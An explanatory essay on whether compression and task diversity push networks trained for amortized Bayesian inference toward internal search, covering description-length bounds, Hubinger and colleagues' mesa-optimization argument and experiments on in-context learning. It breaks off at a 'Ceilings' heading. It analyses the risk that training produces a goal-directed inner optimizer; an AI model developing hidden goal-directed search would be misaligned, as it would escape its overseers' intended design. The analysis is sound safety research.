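# Does compression push networks trained for Bayesian inference toward internal search? Description length, task diversity and the replies

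## Bayesian inference by a trained network, and what would count as search

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs when data arrive. It assigns a probability to each candidate explanation and uses the rules of probability to update those numbers. For many problems the full calculation is too slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it. Such a network takes a whole dataset as input and returns an estimate of how probable each explanation is.

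Training a network for Bayesian inference adjusts its weights until its outputs are good. Several quite different computations could produce those outputs, and one argument in AI safety concerns which of them to expect. The argument has four steps: a general inference procedure takes less information to describe than a store of answers; training favors solutions with short descriptions, especially when the training tasks vary; the short solution is a search; and the search pursues goals. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Some proposals for safer AI, including designs for a non-agentic "scientist AI", rely on inference networks that have no goals. They would lose that advantage if training tended to put a goal-directed search inside such networks.

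### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A puzzle from a psychology experiment shows the arithmetic of Bayesian inference. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked volunteers to imagine an enemy bribing the officers of an army. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. If one of the general's direct subordinates has defected, how likely is it that the general has too?

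The *prior* gives each of the two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 before any evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which is 0.7 if the general defected and 0.3 if he did not. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives scores of 0.35 and 0.15. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.50, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, which is 0.7 for defection and 0.3 for loyalty. If a second direct subordinate also defects, the scores become 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and the probability that the general defected rises to about 0.845.

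The posterior also yields predictions. After the first defection, and before any news of the second subordinate, the probability that the second subordinate defects is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This is the *posterior predictive* probability, the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability.

### Why exact calculation fails

With two hypotheses the sum in the denominator is trivial, but the set of candidate explanations, the *hypothesis space*, is often far larger. A standard example is discovering which variables influence which. Each hypothesis is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows between variables in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18 (OEIS, *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*). A computer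 that scored a billion graphs every second would need about 132 years to score all the ten-variable graphs. At 21 variables the count is roughly 10^80, which *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018) compares with the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Scoring any one graph is easy under common assumptions. The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, the *normalizing constant*, has one term for every graph. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes the posterior as a distribution "known up to an intractable normalization constant".

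There are too many graphs to list, but exact answers are still possible for small numbers of variables because many graphs share parts, and an algorithm can compute a shared part once and reuse it. *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (Eaton and Murphy, 2012) uses this approach to compute the exact posterior probability of each arrow. On a laptop, this took one second for ten variables and six minutes for twenty. The method works only with priors that split into one factor per variable, and it cannot answer questions about longer paths, such as whether one variable is an ancestor of another. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of exact algorithms at about twenty variables.

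Beyond that limit, statisticians mostly sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk through the hypotheses. At each step the algorithm proposes a small change to the current graph, such as adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the new score to the old. The normalizing constant cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed. In the long run the walk visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability, but this can take a very large number of steps. On a benchmark with 441 variables, Nikzad and colleagues found that the standard walk moved on only 0.017 percent of its steps, about one in six thousand. The walk also has to be rerun from the start for each new dataset.

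### Paying once, in training

*Amortized inference* does the computation in advance so that each new dataset gets a quick answer. Gershman and Goodman proposed it as an account of how people reason. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones, and they suspected that people instead store and reuse earlier results. They gave 146 people a series of questions about the disloyal army, including a simple question whose answer forms part of the answer to a harder one. People's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.28 when the simple one came first, but no significant correlation when it came afterwards. The term is slightly older. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) had used it for algorithms that learn from simulated samples to run a probabilistic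 model backwards, from observations to causes.

With a neural network the recipe is a loop:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Draw a dataset at random from that hypothesis.
3. Give the network the dataset, without the hypothesis, and let it assign a probability to every hypothesis.
4. Penalize the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the hypothesis drawn in step 1, and adjust its weights to reduce the penalty.

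In a common variant, the network predicts a held-back data point instead of the hypothesis, and training pushes it toward the posterior predictive distribution. In both cases, the trained network handles a new dataset by reading it as input, without changing its weights, which machine-learning researchers call *in-context learning*.

The posterior minimizes the average penalty, even though it appears nowhere in the training loop. Suppose we simulate a great many armies and keep those in which a given subordinate defected. The general also defected in 70 percent of them. If in every such case the network gives probability q that the general defected, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at an overconfident q = 0.9. The minimum, 0.611, is at exactly q = 0.7, the posterior probability.

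The general statement takes one line. For a given dataset, let p be the true posterior and q the network's output. Then

average penalty = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy of p, measures how much uncertainty the data leave, and the network cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) states the corresponding theorem for predicting the next data point, which is that the Bayesian predictor uniquely minimizes the expected penalty.

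The theorem concerns the best possible predictor. A real network comes close only if it is large enough, it trains on enough simulated data, and optimization does not get stuck. The training loss is also averaged over simulated datasets, so a network can be badly wrong, with almost no increase in that loss, on kinds of data the prior almost never generates. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) note in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that earlier networks of this type store the training prior in their weights, so changing it requires retraining.

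In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) tested how closely transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate the posterior in three families of statistical models: generalized linear models, factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures. They trained a separate network for each particular model and prior. They used a different penalty, a squared error that teaches the network to turn random noise step by step into samples from the posterior, but they prove that simulated pairs of hypothesis and dataset suffice for a class of penalties that includes it. For each of 50 synthetic and 17 real-world datasets, they drew 1,000 samples from the network and compared them with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gold-standard MCMC method, or with the exact solution where one exists.

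One measure is how well a classifier can tell the two sets of samples apart, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. For factor analysis on synthetic data, the networks scored 0.568, while every competing approximation scored above 0.98. For generalized linear models, they scored 0.657 on synthetic data and 0.648 on real data, where they barely beat the best competitor's 0.664. Gaussian mixtures, whose posteriors have several peaks, were harder, with scores of 0.825 and 0.881. With 20 or 50 unknowns, the networks matched the competing methods without beating them, and accuracy fell as test data moved away from the training distribution. So the networks approximate the posterior, sometimes very well, on fairly simple models. Including training, they used much more computation than Monte Carlo.

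### Four things the network might compute

All of these tests, and the theorem about the minimum, concern only the network's outputs, so they don't settle how the network computes them. A lookup table can reach the same optimum. For example, the simplest learner that Stuhlmüller and colleagues describe counts how often each value of a hidden variable occurred in the simulated samples for each combination of observed values. They show that these frequencies converge to the true conditional probabilities as the samples accumulate.

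A network could similarly hold *stored answers*, such as 0.7 for one defection and 0.845 for two. A looser version is a *bag of heuristics*, many narrow rules that each work on part of the inputs ("if most subordinates defected, say the general probably did") and whose combined output looks competent. Heuristics interpolate between familiar cases but tend to break on datasets unlike those in training.

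A *direct general procedure* gives the right posterior for every dataset in a family without considering candidates. The army example has one. If k of the general's direct subordinates defected and m stayed loyal, the probability that he defected is 1 / (1 + (3/7)^(k − m)), for any k and m. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is a more useful case. Suppose y equals w times x plus noise of variance σ², and the prior on the unknown slope w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of w is then Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which can be computed with two sums and a division, without trying out any value of w. Such formulas are rare. Zhu and colleagues contrast this kind of regression with logistic regression, where the outcome is yes or no, the posterior predictive generally has no closed form, and an approximate algorithm is needed.

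*Search over hypotheses* means evaluating several candidates against a criterion, then returning the best or weighting them by their scores. The criterion here is how probable the candidate was beforehand and how well it fits the data. MCMC over graphs is a search in this sense, and so would be a program that scored all 4.2 × 10^18 of them. The definition is broad enough to cover the textbook calculation for the army, which scores two candidates and compares them, although the formula with k and m gives the same number without comparing anything. Eaton and Murphy's program is a borderline case. It never lists whole graphs, but it scores every possible set of direct causes for every variable, which makes 5,120 small candidates for ten variables, so it searches over pieces of graphs. Anyone who claims that a network searches therefore has to say what the candidates are.

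A single method can also combine these kinds. Stuhlmüller and colleagues use their learned conditional probabilities to propose likely explanations, and a Monte Carlo step then accepts or rejects each proposal based on its score. A network might likewise make a guess with a heuristic and refine it with a short search.

In *goal-directed search*, the candidates are actions or plans, and their scores depend on the outcomes they would bring about. An adviser to the army might consider replacing the general, keeping him, or first questioning a subordinate, predict what would follow from each, and recommend the course that loses the fewest battles. The adviser needs the posterior and also a ranking of outcomes, which the posterior does not supply. Even a very large and sophisticated search over hypotheses can lack such a ranking, because it scores hypotheses using only the prior and the data already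 in hand.

### Description length

Comparing how compact these computations are requires a measure of compactness. The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny description length because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The description length of a function is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for every input. Suppose a general has twenty direct subordinates. One program could store a posterior for each of the 1,048,576 patterns of defection and loyalty, and another could use the formula with k and m. Both compute the same function, so its description length is at most the length of the second program. Changing the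 programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice researchers work with upper bounds. Description length does not depend on running time. A program that scores every graph on ten variables needs only a few lines of code, but it would still take those 132 years.

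## Why the shortest map from datasets to posteriors is a general procedure

A network trained for Bayesian inference maps datasets to posteriors. The argument that such a network will develop a goal-directed search has four steps, and they need different kinds of support.

1. A general procedure is shorter than stored answers. This is a claim about programs, and under some idealizations it has a proof.
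2. Training favors short solutions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, nudges the weights to reduce the penalty and never measures the length of a program, so the support has to come from studying how training behaves.
3. The short solution is a search. Some general procedures are formulas that compare nothing, so this step needs a reason why the shortest procedure for the problem at hand compares candidates.
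4. The search pursues goals. This depends on whether the candidates are hypotheses or courses of action.

A proof of the first step leaves the other three open.

### The bound

Take a finite hypothesis space. Suppose that one program lists the hypotheses with their prior probabilities, and that another returns the likelihood of any dataset under any hypothesis. An inference program can then compute the posterior for every possible dataset:

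1. List the hypotheses one at a time.
2. Multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the dataset, and keep the score.
3. Add up the scores.
4. Divide each score by the total.

This is the arithmetic of the disloyal army, run over the whole space. The inference program consists of the prior program, the likelihood program, a loop, a sum and a division. Writing K for description length,

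K(posterior map) ≤ K(prior) + K(likelihood) + c.

The constant c covers the loop, the sum and the division, and does not grow with the number of hypotheses or datasets. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines K for functions in the same way, on a universal machine whose programs mark their own ends. One such program can follow another without a separator, so their lengths add.

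The shortest program for the posterior map is therefore no longer than the enumerating program, and it may be much shorter, as with the formula for the army. But if a table of answers is longer than the enumerating program, it can't be the shortest program.

The proof assumes that the hypothesis space is finite, because otherwise the loop never ends. Cutting an infinite list off after the hypotheses that hold, say, 99.9 percent of the prior gives an approximate posterior, which will be poor for any dataset that only the discarded hypotheses explain. The arithmetic has to be exact, which is possible if all the probabilities are fractions. At least one hypothesis has to give the dataset a probability above zero, or the last step divides by zero. The proof also assumes no limit on the program's running time.

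A program called QUERY avoids the first of these restrictions. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, describe it as a fixed procedure that takes two programs as input, one that draws a hypothesis from the prior and one that checks a condition. QUERY draws a hypothesis, outputs it if it passes the check, and otherwise tries again. If the prior program draws a whole number uniformly from 1 to 180 and the condition is divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, QUERY outputs 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 with equal probability, which is the correct posterior. It works for infinite lists of hypotheses if the condition has a positive probability, but it returns samples rather than probabilities.

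Continuous measurements are harder to handle, because any exact value has probability zero and QUERY would reject forever. Freer and Roy, with Nathanael Ackerman, proved that no program can condition on continuous values in general. They constructed a pair of random quantities whose conditional distribution would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. But Freer and colleagues point out that the calculation becomes possible again if the measurement has certain kinds of independent noise, or if there is a computable formula for the conditional density. In their view, this covers most models that statisticians use. So the bound can fail for continuous data, but mostly in specially constructed cases.

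### A table against a program

A small example shows the size of the gap. A Boolean function of four binary inputs returns 0 or 1 for each of the 16 input combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. Each function is a hypothesis. The prior halves a function's weight for every AND, OR or NOT in its shortest formula. Copying the first input needs no operations, so it has weight 1. "First or second" has weight 1/2. The function that always returns 1 has weight 1/4, because its shortest formula, "first or not first", uses two operations. The weights do not sum to one, but the final division corrects for that. The likelihood is 1 if the function agrees with every label in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

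This prior is a small, computable analogue of the "universal" prior in the theory of description length. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes that prior, which is based on the length of each hypothesis's shortest code.

A dataset gives the correct outputs for 8 of the 16 inputs. There are 12,870 ways to choose the eight inputs and 256 ways to label them, which makes 3,294,720 datasets. Each dataset is consistent with 256 functions. Suppose the labelled inputs are the eight whose first digit is 1, and all the labels are 1. Then copying the first digit, "first or second" and always returning 1 all fit the data, with posterior odds of 4 to 2 to 1, in that order. They disagree about the unlabelled inputs. For 0100, the copying function returns 0 and the other two return 1.

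The crudest useful table stores one bit for each unlabelled input, indicating the more probable output. That takes 8 bits per dataset and 26,357,760 bits in all, or 3.3 megabytes. A table of full posteriors would hold about 843 million probabilities.

The enumerating program first finds the length of every function's shortest formula. It starts with the four functions that copy an input and combines the functions it already has, in order of total length, until it has found all 65,536. Then it follows the four-step recipe. The program takes roughly 400 bytes of Python, or 3,200 bits, so it is about eight thousand times shorter than the table. The table also needs a few lines of Python to look up its entries, so the choice of language doesn't bias the comparison.

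Adding datasets widens the gap in size between the table and the program. If a dataset may label any number of the 16 inputs, from none to all, there are 43,046,721 datasets, and the one-bit table grows to about 230 million bits while the program stays the same.

Description length counts the program itself, not the memory it uses while running. A slightly longer program could compute all 3,294,720 answers when it starts, store them in memory and look up the one it needs. It would then work as a lookup table, but its description length would still be a few hundred bytes. The bound therefore rules out a short program with the answers written into it, but it doesn't rule out one that builds the table as it runs.

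### The compression argument for search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used a similar comparison as a reason to expect search inside trained models. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the *base optimizer*. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that is itself an optimizer.

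The argument concerns tasks in which good performance requires a complex policy, meaning a complicated mapping from situations to actions. Hubinger and colleagues claim that base optimizers generally favor simpler learned algorithms, so training pushes toward a compressed version of the policy, other things being equal. Search is one way to compress it, because a search uses the general structure of the task instead of memorizing the right output for each input. Training has to encode only how to look for a good action, and the search works out the details in each situation. The model also needs less built-in knowledge about which features matter, because it can find them out at run time.

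They expect the effect to be strongest where details vary widely and the high-level structure stays fixed. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, and a heuristic-guided search through possible moves plays well in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise would probably gain nothing from compression.

They illustrate the argument with a model trained on a single maze. The model receives the maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a high description length, while an algorithm that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. A base optimizer that selects for short programs might therefore produce a mesa-optimizer that can solve all mazes, even though a list of turns for the one maze would have been enough.

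Breadth-first search explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. It can be written in about 200 bytes of Python, or 1,600 bits. Storing the correct turn at a junction with two ways forward takes one bit, so the search program is shorter than the list of turns only when the route passes more than roughly 1,600 junctions.

Even in a larger maze, the shortest general solution may not be a search. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get from an entrance to an exit in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. This rule takes less code than breadth-first search and doesn't compare routes. However, it takes detours into dead ends, and the walker can circle forever if some walls are detached from the rest. If the task accepts detours and the mazes have no detached walls, selection for short programs would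 favor the wall rule. Whether the shortest solution is a search therefore depends on details of the task, but the bound requires only that some general procedure is short.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar qualification. They find it fairly plausible that an idealized base optimizer looking for the shortest source code would produce an optimizer, but less clear that realistic training methods would. Their evidence that real training favors simplicity includes a finding that networks tend to fit simple functions even without an explicit penalty on complexity. But a preference for simple functions need not lead training to the shortest program. Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand, and standard optimizers failed to find it from a random start.

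### The price of ignoring time

The program behind the bound is short because it works by brute force. With four Boolean inputs, it may have to combine up to 4.3 billion pairs of functions to find a formula for every function, and a program that stores nothing between datasets repeats this work for each one. With five inputs, there are 4.3 billion functions before any are paired.

A somewhat longer program can be far faster, as Eaton and Murphy's method for causal graphs shows. QUERY, like enumeration, can be very slow. It needs 1/p tries on average, where p is the probability of the condition. That is 30 tries in the divisibility example and an astronomical number for a detailed dataset. Freer and colleagues say they don't intend QUERY to be run as written. They use it to define posteriors and leave the computation to faster algorithms.

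Shaw and colleagues also use a version of description length that counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. As these limits loosen, it falls toward the ordinary description length. When the limits are tight, they exclude the enumerating program, and a table, which answers with a single lookup, may again be the shortest program left. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps per answer, so the limited version applies to it.

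### Few datasets, or few tasks

The 26-million-bit table covers every possible dataset, but training tests a network only on the datasets drawn. A table of just those datasets needs about 22 bits per entry to identify the dataset and 8 bits for the answers. It is shorter than the 3,200-bit program only if training uses fewer than about a hundred datasets. Training for amortized inference can simulate a new dataset at every step, so it soon passes that number.

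But a training set can contain millions of datasets and very few tasks. If every training dataset comes from one of only 50 Boolean functions, a program can list the functions at 16 bits each and run the four-step recipe over the list. The list takes 800 bits, while the code that works out formula lengths takes around 2,000. The list becomes longer than the code at somewhere over a hundred tasks. The program with the list is the *memorizing predictor*, the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, and its posteriors are exactly right for every dataset that training can produce. The *generalizing predictor* uses the full distribution from which those tasks came.

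The memorizing predictor still counts as a search over hypotheses, since it scores 50 candidates. But it would fail on a new function because it assigns zero probability to the other 65,486. With few tasks, pressure toward short programs can favor a predictor that handles any dataset from the old tasks but fails on new tasks.

### The cost of the prior

The bound includes K(prior), which has been small in the examples so far but is large for most priors. Freer and colleagues describe a model of medical diagnosis with 11 diseases and 7 symptoms. For each of these 18, a doctor may know that it is present, know that it is absent, or not know, which gives 3^18 = 387,420,489 situations. Their program answers questions about all of these situations from 95 stored probabilities: 11 for how common the diseases are, 7 for how often each symptom appears without a cause, and 77 for how often each disease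 produces each symptom.

Specifying an arbitrary probability distribution over 18 yes-or-no variables takes 262,143 numbers, and a counting argument shows that most such distributions have no short description. The model needs only 95 numbers because of conditional independence, which means that once the diseases are known, one symptom carries no further information about another. Without this structure, the program would have to store the full list.

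Even then, the general procedure would be shorter than a table of answers, since there are still about 1,500 situations for each of the 262,143 numbers. The same is true in the Boolean example, where an arbitrary prior over the 65,536 functions, stored at 8 bits per function, takes 524,288 bits, a fiftieth of the one-bit table. The general procedure stays shorter because there are far more possible datasets than hypotheses.

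A large prior weakens the third step of the argument. If the prior takes a million bits, replacing enumeration with a cleverer algorithm or a formula changes the total by perhaps a few thousand bits, well under one percent. Pressure toward short descriptions would then act almost entirely on how the network stores its knowledge and do little to favor one inference algorithm over another. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted their argument on an online forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader raised the related objection that a useful optimizer has to contain what training has already learned about the domain, or it will repeat that work at run time. An optimizer that contains this knowledge can be much longer than a bare search routine.

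Widening the hypothesis space eventually requires a longer program as well. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. Legg proves that a predictor needs about n bits if it is eventually to predict correctly on every sequence that some program of at most n bits can generate, even with unlimited time and data. For any predictor, a second program can run the predictor at each step and output the opposite digit. The second program is longer than the predictor by only a constant, so if the predictor is much shorter than n bits, the second program has at most n bits and generates a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong.

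Legg also constructs a predictor, little more than n bits long, that learns to predict every sequence a program of up to n bits can generate. Most of the predictor's bits store the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. No algorithm can calculate this number for every n, because it would have to decide which programs eventually stop producing output. Every Boolean formula can be evaluated, so a few lines of code can list them all. A general inference procedure can be very short if it covers a well-behaved family like this, but not if it covers "all programs".

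### Approximate answers

The bound applies to exact posteriors, but training tolerates small errors. *Two-part codes*, which Shaw and colleagues use to apply description length to networks, measure those errors in bits. A sender transmits a model, then the correct labels encoded with the model's help, to someone who already has the inputs. The better the model predicts, the fewer bits the labels take, and the best model is the one with the lowest total for model and labels together.

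In the Boolean example, a rule such as "predict whichever label is more common in the dataset" fits in about 50 bytes, or 400 bits. The enumerating program is 2,800 bits longer. If its exact posteriors save a tenth of a bit on each predicted label, the savings equal the extra length after 28,000 labels, or 3,500 datasets. Beyond that point, the exact procedure has the lower total description length.

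In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained a network under an explicit penalty of this kind. Each task consisted of ten choices between two options with four features each, and the network had to infer from earlier choices how the features predicted the better option. The training objective was the usual prediction loss plus β times an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network's weights. They expected the network to approximate full Bayesian inference when β is zero, with a separate weight for each feature. At β = 0.01, the result depended on the tasks. If the features came in order of importance, the network learned to rely on the top feature and ignore the rest. If every feature was known to count in an option's favor, it weighted them all equally. With neither kind of information, it kept a separate weight for each feature.

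The first two strategies are heuristics that psychologists had already proposed for human decisions. They neither use a lookup table nor compare candidates. Here a direct penalty on description length moved a network away from the exact posterior, toward a simple rule that applied to every dataset. But the penalty was heavy. If the objective is interpreted as a two-part code, β = 0.01 weights the network's description length as if training contained only 100 tasks. With many more tasks, the same code would give more weight to accuracy, and the heuristics would remain only where they barely worsened predictions.

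Heuristics seem to be no help on some problems. In the forum discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a commenter proposed a game built on SHA-256, a function that scrambles any text into a string of digits with no known pattern. In the single-player version, the player starts with a random string and takes ten turns. Each turn adds an A or a B to the end of the string, then the function scrambles it. The player wins if the first binary digit of the final string is 1. A rule of thumb should win about half the time. A few lines of code that try sequences of moves until one works will almost always win, after two attempts on average. Another commenter, who had argued that heuristics can reach any level of performance, replied that the claim was meant for "realistic" tasks, and admitted not yet knowing how to define such tasks.

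## Why varied tasks are said to favor optimization at run time

The compression argument would apply even to a network trained on a single maze. Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument that depends on variety in the training tasks and on the limits of training effort, not on program length. If the tasks differ a lot, training can't tune a response to each one well, but it might produce a network that works out a good response when given a task.

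### The optimization-power model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. One bit cuts the set of remaining options in half, so picking the best of 1,024 policies takes ten bits. They hypothesize that any guaranteed level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by selecting finely tuned weights, or the trained model can supply them as it runs by selecting an action for each situation. For many models in 2019, training used vastly more computation than running did, and in such cases they expected most of the optimization to happen in training and to produce a network of tuned heuristics. Tic-tac-toe needs only such heuristics, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. They give chess, Go and shogi as examples of tasks where optimization at run time helps, because the best programs of the time ran a hand-coded search during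 play.

In their toy model, an environment consists of N instances, and each instance requires a completely distinct policy. Training supplies P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Producing an algorithm that performs p bits of optimization on each instance uses up f(p) of them. The remaining P − f(p) bits go into tuning, which training has to divide among the N instances. The algorithm doesn't have to divide its own p bits, because it spends them afresh on whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore receives

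(P − f(p)) / N + p

bits in total, where f(p) cannot exceed P. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the p that makes this sum largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(p) is 100p, so that each run-time bit costs 100 training bits and p can be at most 100. The bits per instance are then:

| Instances (N) | p = 0 | p = 50 | p = 100 |
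|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

With ten instances, the best choice is pure tuning. With a thousand, tuning gives each instance only 10 bits, while run-time optimization gives it 100. The switch comes at N = 100 because each run-time bit uses 100 bits of P, so doubling P does not move it. In this model, variety favors run-time optimization only by weakening tuning, and the best achievable total per instance falls from 1,000 bits with ten instances to 100 with a thousand.

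The switch is all-or-nothing because each run-time bit takes the same number of training bits. If each further run-time bit takes more training bits than the last, the change is gradual. With f(p) = p², the best p is N/2 until it reaches the limit of 100, so it is 5 at N = 10 and 50 at N = 100. In general, a further run-time bit is worth having if it takes fewer than N training bits.

It isn't obvious how to count the bits that training supplies. When Hubinger and colleagues posted the argument online, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. Another proposed counting the bits from the share of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in a million does, training has supplied about 20 bits. On that definition, P is not proportional to the number of training steps, since a network can train for thousands of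 steps with almost no improvement.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. Natural selection tunes the behavior of plants directly, but it has to spread that tuning over a very wide range of conditions, so the behavior stays simple. Animals with nervous systems do some of the optimizing themselves, using what they perceive, and humans can find good policies in environments none of their ancestors encountered. Hubinger and colleagues consider the analogy between evolution and training evocative but warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny.

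### Datasets that share structure

The model applies to inference networks if an instance is a dataset and a policy is a way of getting from that dataset to its posterior. But it is unclear what N should be. The example with four binary inputs has 3,294,720 datasets, 65,536 functions and one prior. If each run-time bit takes 100 training bits, the model favors run-time optimization when N counts datasets or functions, and tuning when it counts priors. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is somewhat vague for this reason. They suggest considering what happens as variety increases at one level while staying constant at the others. That gives the direction of the effect, but not the amount of variety at which the model switches from favoring tuning to favoring run-time optimization.

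The division by N is a bigger problem. It is correct only if tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, and datasets drawn from one prior are rarely like that. In the linear regression example, one formula serves every dataset, so any adjustment that brings the network closer to the formula helps on all of them. Suppose that a share s of the tuning carries over to every instance and training has to divide only the rest. Each instance then receives

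(P − f(p)) × (s + (1 − s)/N) + p

bits. With the same P and f as before, a run-time bit now costs each instance 100 × (s + (1 − s)/N) bits of tuning. If s is half a percent, the switch moves from 100 instances to 199. If s is one percent, the cost is above one bit for every N, and run-time optimization never wins, however varied the environment. A cheaper optimizer would survive more sharing, but in a very varied environment the price of a run-time bit has to stay below 1/s.

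Experiments provide evidence of sharing between tasks. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer a hidden function from examples in the input. In such training the loss typically stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly. A transformer trained only on linear regression left this plateau after 35,600 steps. One trained on linear regression and five other kinds of function left it after 1,900, even though linear regression made up only a sixth of each training batch. If the six kinds had needed completely separate tuning, each should have taken about six times as long as it did alone. Kim and colleagues attribute the speedup to structure that the tasks have in common. But when they added a task based on random automata, the transformer learned the other tasks faster and did not learn that one any faster.

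*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni and Jordan, 2020) gives a theoretical result that points the same way. It considers t tasks that share a representation of the input and differ only in a small final part. If the tasks are diverse enough, the number of examples required to learn the representation scales as C(H) + tC(F), where C(H) measures the complexity of the shared part and C(F) that of the task-specific part. If C(H) is 1,000 and C(F) is 10, this sum is 2,000 for a hundred tasks, compared with 101,000 if each task had to learn the representation separately.

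Structure shared across the datasets doesn't count against a general inference procedure, which may exploit exactly that structure, but it does weaken the argument from variety to search. The regression formula adapts immediately to a new dataset without comparing candidates. If p counts only bits gained by internal search, the formula has p = 0 and belongs to the tuning term. If p measures how narrowly the network selects its output by any means, the formula has a high p, but then the model favors run-time computation in general, of which search is only one kind.

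### The cost of building an optimizer

The model also assumes that f(p) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. The forum reader who objected that a useful optimizer has to contain domain knowledge called this justification blatantly false for all but the most idealized optimizers. One of the reader's examples was finding the longest path through a network, which is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops. An author replied that f obviously varies with the environment, but that the model only requires f to be relatively independent of it. The author expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard a given amount is to achieve. The reader had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

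For inference, whether f grows with N depends on what N counts. The chess and Go programs were given the exact rules of their games, while an inference network has to learn its scoring rule, the prior and the likelihood, from simulated examples. If N counts datasets from one prior, the scoring rule is the same for ten datasets as for ten million, and f can stay constant. If N counts families of statistical models, each new family may bring a new likelihood, and f grows. If each new instance added one training bit to what a run-time bit requires, run-time optimization would never be worthwhile.

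Experiments on small networks support the assumption in simple cases. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general solution finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This solution appeared only when the set was large enough, and beyond that point the number of training steps it took to appear did not depend on the size of the set.

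Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, gave a one-layer transformer a list of labelled items, followed by a repeat of one item without its label. The general solution finds the matching item in the list and copies its label. The time to learn it rose in proportion to the length of the list. The difficulty of learning a general solution thus seems to depend more on the problem than on the number of tasks, and in the experiments of Kim and colleagues it fell as the tasks became more varied. But finding matches in the input is a very simple operation, and the same may not hold for an elaborate search.

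Even when f(p) is low enough, training may not find the optimizer. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. The formula leaves this out because it lets training pick the best p directly.

### Ceilings

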